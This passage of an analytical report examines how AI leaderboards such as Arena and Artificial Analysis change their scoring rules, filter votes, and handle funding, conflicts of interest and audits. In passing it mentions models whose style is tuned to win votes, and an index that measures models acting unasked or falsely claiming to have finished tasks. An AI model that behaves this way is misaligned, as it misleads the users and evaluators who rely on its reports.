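The new votes come from much the same users, though, and those users keep asking similar things, so training on past Arena conversations can help a model with their other prompts, as Singh and colleagues found. A developer can also learn what voters like. If voters choose an answer with bullet points over the same answer in plain text 55% of the time, adding bullet points raises a model's rating by about 35 points against an otherwise identical rival. Roughly 800 head-to-head votes give an 80% chance of detecting a preference that strong, and the developer can use that knowledge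 in every later model.

New votes won't remove such a gain, because the new voters share the preference. The Ladder wouldn't either, because a real gain of 35 points would pass any reasonable margin. The rating correctly describes how often these voters will choose the model, but the model has no such advantage with users who don't care about bullet points.

Roelofs and colleagues concluded from Kaggle competitions that a mismatch between the test data and the data that matter may be a bigger problem than reuse of the test set, and the same is probably true of arenas. An operator can look for the mismatch by comparing a model's rating with its results from a different group of voters or on a different mix of prompts. It can also reduce the reward for style by stripping the formatting from answers before people vote, as SciArena does, though developers could still tailor the length and tone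 of their models' answers to the voters.

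## What happens when the scoring rules change

Operators often have good reasons to change their rules, such as a bias in the votes or a test that the best models have mastered. But readers who see only the new scores may mistake the effect of the change for progress or decline.

Rule changes fall into four groups, which differ in what an operator needs in order to recompute old scores.

| What changes | Example | What recomputing old scores takes |
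|---|---|---|
| Which data count | Arena drops votes on heavily repeated prompts | The stored votes |
| How the operator models the data | Arena adjusts ratings for the length of answers | The stored votes and the length of each answer |
| Which tests the leaderboard includes | Artificial Analysis swaps easy tests for harder ones | Running every old model on the new tests |
| What a measure means | Arena counts failed commands instead of the time an agent takes to recover from one | Records of the old sessions |

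Refitting ratings to stored votes takes little compute, but running old models on new tests takes a lot and becomes impossible once a developer has withdrawn a model.

### The same votes, a different order

Suppose A wins 55% of its battles against B. The log-odds are ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20, which puts A about 35 points ahead. Suppose also that A tends to write longer answers and that voters tend to prefer them. An operator can add answer length to the Bradley–Terry model as a covariate, an extra variable that absorbs its effect on the votes:

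ln(odds that A beats B) = θ_A − θ_B + β × x

Here x is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and β is the advantage per unit of extra length. The computer estimates β and all the strengths together. If A's log-odds against B are 0.20 and length accounts for 0.25, the difference in strength is 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, so A falls about 9 points behind B even though the votes are the same.

The fit can separate the effect of answer length from model strength because answer lengths vary. If model A does better against model B when its answer is much longer, the extra wins count as an effect of length. If A's answers were always longer by the same amount, battles between A and B could not separate length from strength, and the estimate of the length effect would depend entirely on battles between other pairs of models.

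Arena calls its adjustment of this kind "style control", and it covers formatting as well as length. It moved the experimental Llama 4 Maverick from second place to fifth. The usual objection is that a longer answer may be better because it covers more, in which case the adjustment takes away credit the model earned. The unadjusted rating predicts how people on the site will vote on the answers they get, while the adjusted rating predicts how they would vote if both answers had the same style. The adjusted rating is more useful to someone who suspects that developers have tuned their models' style to win votes. There is a good case for showing both.

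A single β also assumes that length helps equally on every kind of prompt. On 26 August 2025, Arena reported that style had a different effect in search, where models answer using web results, than in ordinary chat. It made the ordinary Bradley–Terry model the default for its Search board while studying the difference. Since then, a model's search and text ratings may have differed partly because Arena calculates them differently.

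Arena added two more covariates in May 2026, when it began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats. It had been turning 10% of those chats into battles since March, and it found two biases in the votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. A simple version of the corrected formula is

ln(odds that the left model wins) = θ_left − θ_right + β₁ × d + β₂ × s

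where d is 1 for one of these inserted battles and 0 for any other, and s is 1 if only the left model shares a company with the earlier turns, −1 if only the right model does, and 0 otherwise. Arena uses the correction on its text, vision, search and document boards.

The preference for the left side should have little effect on the ratings, since each model is probably on the left about half the time. The company effect is more serious because it favours companies whose models people already use. If it raised a model's win rate from 50% to 55% in a third of its battles, the model's uncorrected rating would be about 12 points too high. The correction may go slightly too far, because people who choose to use a company's model probably like its manner, and the correction could remove some of that real preference. Still, correcting the ratings seems right, because otherwise they would reward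 models for already being popular.

### Which votes count

A filter changes the ratings only if the votes it removes differ from the rest. Suppose model A wins 52% of its battles against model B, but 70% of the battles that used heavily repeated prompts, which make up a tenth of the total. If a filter removes those battles, A wins exactly half of the rest, and its 14-point rating lead disappears.

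Arena strengthened two filters on 14 July 2025. In outline, the first counts how often each exact prompt appears, treats the most frequent 0.5% as over-represented, and keeps only a limited number of battles for each of those prompts. The second uses a language model to find conversations in which the user tried to learn a model's identity, for example by asking its name. Nine days later, Arena also changed how it weights battles and calculates its intervals.

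Arena added its filter for anomalous voters on 17 September 2025 because it considered their votes arbitrary, but it did not publish a threshold. Random votes pull every win rate towards 50%, so removing them should widen the gaps between models. If 5% of votes are random and model A beats model B in 60% of the others, A's lead is about 67 points with the random votes and 70 without them.

Some filters remove votes that belong on another board. When Google's image model nano-banana became popular in the summer of 2025, visitors began asking for pictures on boards where the models could only write text. Arena removed those battles from the vision board on 2 September and from the text board on 8 September. On 16 October it narrowed its Coding category, which had included prompts that only looked like code, such as text with formatting marks. Arena applied the new definition to old votes too,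 and reported that the category was smaller but more accurate. Having fewer votes widens the margins of error, but the old margins were narrower only because they included votes on prompts that weren't about coding.

These rules apply to every model, but a few changes have affected only one. On 12 July 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on its code, vision, document and search boards, using only votes from 1 July onwards. The model had joined the search board on 15 June and the other three on 10 June, so the change removed two to three weeks of votes. The changelog gives no reason and does not mention the text board. Discarding half of a model's votes widens its margin of error by about 41%, and Arena kept the older votes for Fable 5's rivals. The change may well have been justified, but readers can't judge it without knowing why Arena dropped the June votes.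 On 4 August, by contrast, Arena explained that the scores of two Cosmos3 image models had changed because they now came from the developer's own service instead of another company's.

### Redefined measures

In autumn 2026, Arena kept two of the signals on its agent leaderboard but changed what they measured.

Steerability originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake immediately after the user corrected it, so a model had to make mistakes to score. Suppose that in 100 turns, model X makes 20 mistakes and fixes 16 of them when corrected, while model Y makes two and fixes one. X scores 80% and Y 50%, although most people would rather work with Y. Since 30 September, Arena has evaluated every turn that it can judge, so a model also gets credit for getting things right the first time. If the score were simply the share of turns without a mistake, Y would lead by 98% to 80%. Arena's actual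 formula also gives repeated corrections more weight than a single one.

The other signal concerned bash calls, the commands that an agent types into a terminal. It measured how many turns a model took to recover after a failed command, so it ignored sessions in which nothing failed. The simple rules for spotting failures also wrongly flagged searches that correctly found nothing, and missed failures inside chains of commands. On 12 October, Arena replaced the rules with a language model that judges each call, and replaced recovery time with the number of failures per call. It also renamed the signal Bash Reliability and warned that many models' scores had shifted.

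The new definitions are clearly better than the old ones, but they have weaknesses. A model that splits its work into many small commands will have a lower failure rate than one that uses a few long commands. A model with ten failures in 200 calls has a failure rate of 5%, while one with six failures in 60 calls has a rate of 10%, even if both finished the same job. The judge can also be wrong, and replacing it would be another change of rules. Operators sometimes have to make such a change even when they would prefer to leave a test alone. Artificial Analysis had to change the grader for one of its tests in the first half of 2026 because Google had deprecated the old grading model.

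### Replacing the tests in an index

A composite index changes most when its operator replaces the tests. Late in 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 tied for first with 73 points on version 3.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, according to AIgazine's *AI model index shows Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 leading*. After version 4.0 replaced three of the tests in January 2026, the top models scored 50 or below, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*.

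The three tests that left the index were MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU; LiveCodeBench, a programming test; and the 2025 problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that one of the replacements was CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems on which GPT-5.2 had the highest score, 11.6%. Swaps like this are enough to explain the fall. For example, if an index averages ten equally weighted tests, and a model scores 90% on each of the three that leave and 15% on each of the three that replace them, its index score falls by 22.5 points.

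Changes then became more frequent. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1 in June, and by early December the index had reached version 5.0.2, the ninth version in under six months. Two reasons for the changes recur in the announcements. The first is saturation, which led to the removal of the instruction-following test IFBench in June and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in September. The second is making the index harder to game. Tests with private questions or answers made up 18% of the index's weight in June, 40% in version 4.2 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), released on 4 September, 45% in version 4.3, and 60% in version 5.0, released on 27 October.

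Some tests stayed but became harder. Version 2 of CritPt has 70 questions, and Artificial Analysis (2026) excludes the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both models solved the other 30 every time, their scores on the full set would be about 84% and 78%. In that case, dropping the 30 questions almost doubles the gap between the models without adding evidence about which is better.

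### One model, several scores

The following scores come from the announcements of successive versions. A dash marks a version for which those announcements give no figure.

| Model | June to August 2026 (v4.1 or v4.1.1) | September (v4.3) | October (v5.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 59 | 47 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | – | 53 | 57 |
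| GLM-5.3 | – | 42 or more | 32 |

GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example because both of its scores are for the same effort setting. It scored 59 in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), and 47 on version 4.3, according to the company's announcement of that version. Comparing Sol's July score with GPT-6 Astra's 53 in September would make OpenAI's newer model look six points worse, although it scored six points higher than Sol on version 4.3. Sol's score on Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents fell even more, from 80 in July to 55 in September.

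The three older models lost between 10 and 12 points, so subtracting 11 from a summer score gives roughly the score on version 4.3. A fixed adjustment doesn't work for the move to version 5.0, because Astra gained four points while GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, lost at least ten. The gap between them grew from at most 11 points in September to 25 in October.

The new tests are a large part of the reason. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which asks agents to carry out scientific work in a terminal, Astra scored 63% and the best open-weight model that people could already download scored 13%. That test has a weight of 15%, so it alone accounts for 7.5 index points of the gap between the two. The difficulty of the new tests probably explains more of the gap than open-weight developers tuning their models to the old public tests. If tuning were the main cause, the gaps should be widest on the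 private tests, but Artificial Analysis found the widest gaps on Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, neither of which is private.

The comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol also changed within days. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reproduces an early assessment that described the two models' performance on the index as "similar". Astra led by four points on version 4.2, and by 9 September Artificial Analysis (2026) put its lead at six points on version 4.3.

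The weights help explain the shift. Astra scored about 45 rating points below Sol on GDPval-AA, which tests professional tasks, and about 90 points above it on AA-Briefcase, which tests long office projects. The June index gave GDPval-AA a weight of 20% and did not include AA-Briefcase. In September the weights were 10% and 15%. AA-Briefcase converts 20 rating points into one percentage point. If GDPval-AA uses the same rate, the new weights moved Astra up about 0.9 index points relative to Sol. Most of Astra's six-point lead came from its 19-point advantage on the new Terminal-Bench 4.0, which contributed 1.9 index points, and its much lower hallucination rate, which contributed another two.

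None of these versions gives the one correct comparison. Someone who wants an agent for office work has reason to prefer the September weights, while someone whose work resembles the GDPval-AA tasks might prefer the June ones. Effort settings also matter more under the new tests. When version 5.0 replaced 4.3, the gap between the lowest and highest settings of GPT-6.1 Sol grew from 10 points to 20.

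### Retiring a benchmark

Operators sometimes abandon a test. OpenAI, which introduced SWE-bench Verified, stopped using it in February 2026 because models had seen its projects in training. The public leaderboard stayed open, so companies can still quote records on the test.

Retiring a test breaks the historical record because new models are no longer run on it and most old models are never run on its replacement. The damage is smaller if someone keeps running the old test. Artificial Analysis removed IFBench from its index but still runs it on new models, so models from before and after the change can be compared on that test. Artificial Analysis no longer reports MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench or AIME 2025. Running a saturated test costs money and reveals little about the leading models, but it can still separate small and cheap models, which are further from the ceiling.

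### Four ways to keep scores comparable

An operator can **backfill**, or recompute old scores under the new rule. How much work this takes depends on what changed. For a new vote filter or covariate, Arena only has to refit its ratings. For a new grader, an operator has to grade the stored answers again, as Artificial Analysis did in August 2026. For a new test, an operator has to run the models on it, which on version 5.0 cost $10.04 per task for Claude Opus 5.5 and $0.96 for GPT-6.1 Terra. An operator could not have run Claude Fable 5 in mid-June because the model was unavailable.

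Backfilling also takes time. In May 2026, Arena planned to add the older votes from inserted battles over the following month, so for several weeks the ratings would include only some of them. For the two redefined agent signals, it promised recalculated old scores "soon". Backfilling also overwrites history unless the operator keeps the old figures. The 9 September assessment of GPT-6 Astra contains only version 4.3 scores and omits the word "similar", which was used earlier.

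Publishing scores under both the old and new rules for the same models shows how the change affected each one. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, keeps scores from version 4.3.2 next to those from version 5.0. This requires running two tests for a time, and readers have to choose between two scores for each model. Companies will tend to quote whichever score makes their model look better.

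An operator can also add a new board and leave the old one unchanged. In November 2025, Arena introduced an Expert board for the hardest prompts, about 5.5% of the total, instead of removing easier prompts from the main ranking. The smaller board is less precise, because with 5.5% of the votes its margins of error are about 4.3 times as wide as those of a board with all the votes.

If some models have taken both an old and a new test, their results can be used to put models that took only one on the same scale. Schools also use this method, called item response theory, to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the version used for its index.

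As a simplified example, suppose model A scores 90% and model B scores 75% on an old test, and on a new test B scores 30% and model C scores 55%. A and C never took the same test, but we can compare them through B using log-odds, which the Bradley–Terry model also uses. On the old test, A's log-odds are 2.20 and B's are 1.10, so A is 1.10 ahead. On the new test, B's are −0.85 and C's are 0.20, so C is 1.05 ahead. This puts A about 0.05 ahead of C, and we can predict that A would score about 56% on the new test.

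The prediction for A depends entirely on B's scores on the two tests. If each test has 500 tasks, sampling error in those two scores alone gives the prediction a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Using ten linking models with independent errors would reduce that to about 1.1. Adding linking models does not remove a bias they share, for example if their developers all trained them on the old test. The method also assumes that the two tests measure the same ability, which is a strong assumption when an index moves from exam questions to office projects.

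*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the approach behind Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, makes the simpler assumption that accuracy rises in a roughly straight line with capability until the benchmark becomes too easy or too hard, where the score stays at 100% or 0%. A score at either limit shows only that the model lies beyond the test's range, so saturated tests make poor links. Like arena ratings, the scale needs fixed points, so the index uses two anchor models to set the zero and the size of a point.

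Linked scores can still change when other models join, because new results change the estimated difficulty of the tests. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* presents this as a disadvantage of Epoch AI's index and favours the ADeLe method, which uses fixed scales to rate what each question demands. A model's score then depends on its own answers and the accuracy of those ratings, but not on other models' results. Artificial Analysis now publishes both an Intelligence Index, which changes with the tests, and a new Progress Index, which uses item response theory to put models released years apart on one scale.

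The easiest measure is to give each set of rules a version number and keep a copy of the scores. Raschka's page includes a snapshot from 24 October 2026, three days before version 5.0. Artificial Analysis keeps a dated history of its versions, with the weights for most of the recent ones. A snapshot lets readers check old claims, but it can't include new models and it keeps any errors in the old rules.

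A leaderboard can also freeze part of a score. For its index, Artificial Analysis freezes each model's AA-Briefcase rating when the model joins and converts it to a percentage with a fixed formula, so new competitors can't change an older model's index score. Freezing doesn't protect a score from a change in how it is calculated, though. In September 2026, the company began fitting the ratings with a term for each judge's reliability, much as *am-ELO* does for human voters. The order of the models stayed largely the same, but the ratings moved.

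### When to correct old scores

If scoring rules change in the same week that a new model comes out, readers can't easily tell how much of a gain comes from the model. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis said it had held back updates to keep its index steady through several major launches. But it decided that it could not wait for version 5.0, because models were improving so quickly.

An error that affects every model equally does little harm to a ranking. If a grader wrongly fails 3% of every model's correct answers, the order stays about the same, and the operator can wait for the next planned version to fix the error. The case for an immediate correction is stronger if the error hurts some models more than others. The programming test SciCode used to fail any program that ran for more than 60 seconds, which penalised models whose code was correct but slow. Artificial Analysis raised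 the limit to 300 seconds in September and regraded the results, which was better than keeping the mistake for consistency.

Such errors can affect some models much more than others. When the graders changed in August, most models' scores moved by less than a point, but Artificial Analysis reported that Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. On the September index, two points separated first place from third, so keeping the old graders could have placed a model several ranks too low.

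New weights or a new selection of tests are different, because the old index correctly measured another mix of abilities. Recomputing old scores is still useful for comparing models today, but the operator should keep the old series and treat the new one as a separate measure. Otherwise the record will show GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 47 at release, although buyers who chose it in July saw a score of 59.

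Changing the rule only for new models is usually the worst option, because the list then mixes scores that look comparable but are not. Changing several things at once is also a problem, even if all older models are rescored. Between July and September, the index behind GPT-5.6 Sol's score got new tests, new weights and new graders, and the published totals do not show how much of the 12-point drop came from each. An operator that keeps its raw results could recompute the scores after each change and publish the difference at little extra cost.

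## Who runs the leaderboards and who can check them

When an operator publishes old and new scores side by side, readers can see what a rule change did, but they still have to trust the operator about everything it keeps private. Arena decides which models visitors see and how often, which votes count, and which results stay secret, though its published policy limits some of these powers. Since September 2025 it has also sold evaluations to the labs whose models it ranks.

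### Arena's current rules

| Rule in Arena's policy | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| A listed model must come from its original maker and be open to the global public, through downloadable weights, an API or a service such as ChatGPT | A company holding a rank with a model that nobody else can try |
| A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before its score appears | A lucky first few dozen battles producing a new leader |
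| A company that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical | A repeat of the Llama 4 Maverick episode |
| The same company must publicly commit to releasing the model within two weeks of the score | A company advertising a rank for a model that never comes out |
| The company must keep the model available for 30 days | A company withdrawing a costly model as soon as it has earned a rank |
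| Every battle must include at least one public model | Visitors' votes going to pairs of models that nobody can use |
| At least 20% of battles must be between public models only | Private tests crowding out the public ranking |

The penalty for breaking the release, identity or access rules is removal until Arena can test the model again. Removal corrects the list but comes too late to undo the launch-day publicity. The 30-day rule gives Arena time to measure a model properly. A model that drew votes as fast as Claude Opus 4.6, about 290 a day, would collect about 8,700 in 30 days, enough for a margin of about ±7 points.

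Only companies that want a public score before release have to give the written confirmation. A company can test a model anonymously and then release it in the ordinary way without giving one. If the tested and released versions differ, new votes on the released version will reveal the difference only gradually.

Under the 20% rule, 40% of all answers visitors read could still come from models the public can't use, if each of the other 80% of battles includes one unreleased model.

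A company also has more control over a private test than over a public one. It can withdraw an unreleased model or drop it after seeing the result, whereas Arena finishes every test of a public model and publishes the score.

The strict rule on public models keeps companies from choosing a lucky rating. If a company could choose between its model's rating after 1,000 votes and its rating after 2,000, the higher of the two would be about 3 points too high on average, through luck alone. The same reasoning applies to private tests, where a company can choose among whole models.

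### How the rules have changed

LMSYS (2024) published the early policy, when Arena was still an academic project. The table compares its 31 May 2024 version with LMArena's (2025) version of 27 May 2025, Arena's version of 30 April 2026, and the current version.

| | May 2024 | May 2025 | April 2026 | Current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes before listing | Until the rating is stable | 3,000, or fewer if the interval is narrow enough | At least 1,000 | At least 1,000 |
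| How often public models appear | No figures | Exact weights | Usually equal, with extra for new and leading models | Usually equal, with unspecified adjustments |
| Votes released to the public | 20%, with prompts and answers | All votes behind the ranking, from July 2025 | A fraction | A fraction |
| Data for developers of unreleased models | Up to 20% of the votes | Up to 20% of the votes | Conversation data, no limit stated | Conversation data, no limit stated |
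| Minimum period of access | Two weeks | Two weeks | 30 days | 30 days |
| Developer's own system prompt | Not mentioned | May recommend one | May choose one | Not mentioned |

Arena has mostly tightened its rules for developers but weakened its promises about its own disclosures. Its current policy no longer offers developers a choice of system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. A developer could use that choice to give a model a tone that voters like but that its other users never see. The policy has also dropped the one-day advance notice of a public score that developers could request in 2024 and 2025.

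The sampling rules show the second trend. In May 2025 a new model had a weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes, the top ten models had a weight of 3, and other models had a weight of 1. If 100 models were active, with five new and ten others in the top ten, the weights would add up to 140. Each new model would then fill 3.6% of the places in battles, each top model 2.1%, and each of the rest 0.7%. Outsiders could compare those figures with what they saw on the site, where Singh and colleagues had earlier found single models in up to 34% of battles on some days. They can't do that with "adjustments for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience", because the phrase gives no figures.

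Arena also now has more discretion over which models it retires. In 2025 it could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its maker had two newer models in the same series, or if more than three providers offered better models at the same price or less. Now one newer model is enough, as are "multiple" cheaper and better models, and Arena lists these only as examples of reasons for retiring a model.

The change to data sharing may be the most important. In 2024, LMSYS let developers see data on their own models early but promised to release the same data to the public later. Under the current policy, developers receive conversations from their private tests, but Arena chooses what portion to release to the public.

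### What an outsider can recompute

In 2024 the website, the model-serving software and the ranking code were all open source, so anyone could run a copy of the whole arena. Arena now says that its open ranking code and released data together let anyone audit the leaderboard. The amount of data Arena releases limits how good an audit can be.

LMArena (2025) reported in April that it had released 200,000 of the roughly 3 million votes it had collected, or about 7%. In January 2026, LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* listed 50 million votes and 145,000 openly released battles since the previous May, or about 0.3%. Many of the 50 million votes were for images, video and other kinds of output, and some probably never counted towards a ranking, so the share released for any one board may be higher.

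If Arena publishes a rating with a margin of ±5 and an outside auditor refits it using a random sample of the votes, the size of that sample determines how large an error must be for the auditor to detect it.

| Share of the votes released | How far the auditor's rating may differ from Arena's by chance |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 20% | ±10 points |
| 0.3% | ±93 points |

With 20% of the votes, the auditor could find a serious error, but not one as small as the gap between the top two models. With 0.3%, the check is almost useless for a single model.

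To judge how a leaderboard filters votes, an auditor needs the removed votes as well as the counted ones. Suppose models A and B meet 10,000 times and win 5,000 battles each. A filter then removes 200 of B's wins, which gives A a 7-point lead, the same as Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in November 2026. An auditor who refits the remaining 9,800 votes will also get 7 points and conclude that the ranking is correct.

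Arena has a reason to be careful about publishing the votes it removes, because people who plant votes could learn from them how to avoid detection. The main defences LMArena listed in May 2025 included limits on daily votes from each internet address, checks for bots and a delay before each update so that staff could deal with problems by hand. Publishing how many votes each filter removed would reveal much less than publishing the votes.

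The records of private tests are also missing. Both early policies said that released data might include battles with unlisted models, labelled "anonymous". Outsiders can't tell from that label whether ten unlisted models came from ten companies or from one.

### How Arena makes money

In 2024 LMSYS said that the project's only funding was unconditional gifts of money, cloud credits or credits for using models. When the project became a company in April 2025, LMArena wrote that it had not "fully worked out the business model" but that AI companies wanted neutral evaluation services. It began selling such services five months later.

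| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Arena raises $100 million, with the venture firm a16z and the University of California's investment arm leading the round |
| September 2025 | It launches its paid service, AI Evaluations |
| January 2026 | It raises $150 million at a $1.7 billion valuation, with annualized revenue of $30 million |
| June 2026 | Annualized revenue reaches $100 million |
| October 2026 | It raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation |

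LMArena announced the first funding round, and Arena announced the June revenue figure. The valuations and the January revenue come from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The investors in the latest round include the venture arms of Salesforce and Dell, which both sell AI products.

The $100 million is annualized revenue, which scales a recent period's sales up to a full year. Arena's chief executive acknowledges that the revenue depends on use and is not recurring, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). The research firm Sacra reports that customers pay based on the number of battles, votes and prompts in their evaluations.

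Charging by use gives Arena a financial interest in how much labs test. If labs pay for each private test, a lab that tries 27 versions with 1,000 votes each buys nine times as much as a lab that tries three. A strict limit on private versions would then cost Arena money. Customers who pay by use can also leave quickly, which gives a large lab more bargaining power than it would have under a long contract.

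Someone has to pay for a leaderboard, however. Arena gives visitors free access to expensive models and pays other companies to run many of them. Its rival Yupp also offered free access and sold evaluations to AI labs. Yupp attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying labs, but announced on 31 March 2026 that it was shutting down because its product had not found a strong enough market, according to IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026).

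### The case for Arena's neutrality

When LMArena launched the paid service, it committed to evaluating every model with the same method, reserving a sizeable part of its sampling for public and open-source models, keeping important datasets and research public, and offering flexible prices to non-profit institutions and makers of open-weight models. Its chief executive argued on the podcast Latent Space that companies can't pay to get on or off the public leaderboard.

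Arena also has a commercial reason to be honest. Customers value its rankings because other people believe them, and proof that it had sold a rank could destroy the business. Labs that buy private tests want accurate results too, since flattering ones would lead them to release the wrong model.

In June 2025 LMArena also argued that, because about 70% of each month's prompts are new, no model could prepare for them, however many variants a company tested. New prompts prevent memorisation, but they don't remove the luck in choosing the best of many variants or stop a developer from learning what voters like.

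These arguments are a good response to concerns about bribery, but most of the complaints are about other things. Even if Arena keeps the commitments and applies one method to every model, it can still give an advantage to the companies that run the most tests, receive the most conversations and appear in the most battles.

With the October funding, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which covers how often models act without being asked, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. OpenAI's models took several of the top places, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena described itself as a neutral third party. Buyers and governments may rely on such an index when they judge whether a model is safe, so the financial relationship matters more here than in a ranking of chat styles.

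### Critics with something to sell

Many of Arena's best-informed critics have commercial interests of their own. *The Leaderboard Illusion* came partly from Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. Surge AI, which wrote the harshest attack on Arena, sells data and evaluation services to AI companies. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* lists Surge among the firms that use public benchmarks to help sell these services. One of Surge's tests, GDP.pdf, is part of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which competes with Arena for readers' attention.

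Surge AI argues that Arena visitors skim two answers for a couple of seconds and choose the longer or better-formatted one. It checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about the rate expected if visitors had voted by coin toss. If all of Arena's votes were that poor, the leaderboard could hardly separate strong models from weak ones, but it does so reliably. Sampling close calls or counting ties as disagreements would explain the figure. How to interpret the percentage therefore depends mainly on how Surge chose the votes.

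Surge's individual examples are more convincing because anyone can check them. In one, the voter preferred an answer stating that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches, and the rectangular one has 117. Arenas have no answer key for catching such mistakes.

Other sellers have built their own arenas. The data-labelling company Scale AI announced SEAL Showdown six days after Arena launched its paid service, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). It uses votes from contributors in more than 100 countries and can rank models by region, profession and age group. Like Arena's visitors, the contributors are unpaid and get free access to leading models. Knowing who the voters are would help with the complaint that Arena's crowd is unrepresentative, but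 not with the conflict of interest.

### Other ways to run a leaderboard

Artificial Analysis runs the tests for its index itself instead of relying on public votes, and it gives increasing weight to private tests. It made one of these, AA-Briefcase, itself, according to its *AI Model Evaluations*. For a test of business workflows, it keeps private a set of tasks that it made with the software company Zapier, as it announced in September 2026.

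Private questions are much harder to train on, and all models face the same ones. But outsiders can't check them for mistakes the way they can with public questions. If a private test contains a wrong answer, developers see only a low score and have to persuade the operator to investigate.

An operator's partners can also be a problem. Artificial Analysis ranks Google DeepMind's models, and on 10 November 2026 it announced a benchmark for work with complex visual files that it launched with the lab. That doesn't mean the test favours Google, but a lab that helps write a test may understand better than its rivals what the test rewards, even if its staff never see the final questions. Operators could address this by stating who wrote the tasks, who has seen them and when.

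Academic and open boards are easier to check. SWE-bench Verified has public tasks and published results for each one, so Xu and colleagues could estimate the winner's curse, and Liu, Liu and colleagues could compare the leaders task by task, without the operator's help. However, public tasks can leak into training data. Academic operators also make subjective decisions. LMSYS admitted in 2024 that it chose which models to add in a "rather ad-hoc" way, based on what it thought the community wanted, because it lacked the resources to test them all.

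Kaggle freezes a competition's final ranking with a second test set, and an arena could do something similar a few times a year. Each company would enter one model by a deadline, and the operator would discard all earlier votes so that no company benefits from a lucky early score. With ten finalists, 25,000 battles would give each model 5,000 votes and a margin of about ±10 points.

The result would go out of date quickly, though, because first place can change within days, as it did on Arena in November 2024. A company that missed the deadline would have to wait months for a rank, and readers would probably keep using the live board in the meantime. A frozen final would work better as an occasional check on the live ranking than as a replacement for it.

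### A public log of every test

The easiest safeguard is to publish a list of every test each developer has run, including the failures. Leaderboard operators already have these records. Readers could then correct a top score for the number of versions the developer tested, which they now have to guess.

Developers would object that the log reveals their plans. Rivals would take a sudden burst of 20 tests as a sign that a launch is near, and a list of poor scores could embarrass a company even if it never meant to release those versions. The operator could meet most of this objection by publishing the number of versions on the day the model comes out and their scores a few months later. The count would be enough to show whether a lead came from one attempt or 27.

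The log would miss tests that a developer ran under another company's name or on another platform. Tests under another company's name are a real weakness, and an operator would need a rule that makes partners declare whose model they are submitting. Tests on other platforms are less of a problem. If a company picks its best version using votes from another platform, the real gain in popularity carries over to its Arena score, but the luck in those votes doesn't.

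### Limits on variants

For the same reason, a limit on private variants would reduce the luck in Arena's scores even if companies moved their extra tests elsewhere. The main losers would be Arena, which would sell less testing, and visitors who enjoy trying unreleased models. Small developers might also lose out, since they can't easily recruit their own panels of voters.

A limit on tests has the advantage over a log of not revealing a company's plans, but it is easier to evade. A developer can call its tenth version a new model, and the operator has to decide whether it is. If the operator also published the number of tests, outsiders might notice when a company had stretched the definition of a new model.

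### No retraction

An operator could extend its rule for public models to private ones, so that a company can't cancel a test it has started or keep the result secret. Singh and colleagues wanted this for every version. It would remove the incentive to keep testing versions until one gets a lucky score, because the other scores would be public too.

Secrecy is the biggest obstacle to checking leaderboards, and it is hard to end because labs that have to publish poor results may take their tests and money elsewhere. Some tests also fail for technical reasons, such as a server that returns empty answers, and publishing those scores would be misleading. A workable rule might let a company withdraw a faulty version as long as the withdrawal is recorded. The other scores would be published only if the company later released a model from the same family. Companies could still hide a whole failed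 family, but no public score would depend on the hidden results.

### Ganhotra's audit trail

A log of tests would show how often developers tried, but not whether the test itself was any good. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, addresses that problem with the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The software researcher wants operators to publish five things with each score:

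- how people reviewed the tasks, and which ones they removed
- any requirements that the tests check but the task descriptions omit
- what the operator did to limit leaks into training data
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner tasks, if part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest

The article, accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, uses SWE-bench Verified and its successor, SWE-Bench Pro, as evidence. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended the harder SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July it had five software engineers review each suspect task in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, found that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. It published the finding without listing the broken tasks.

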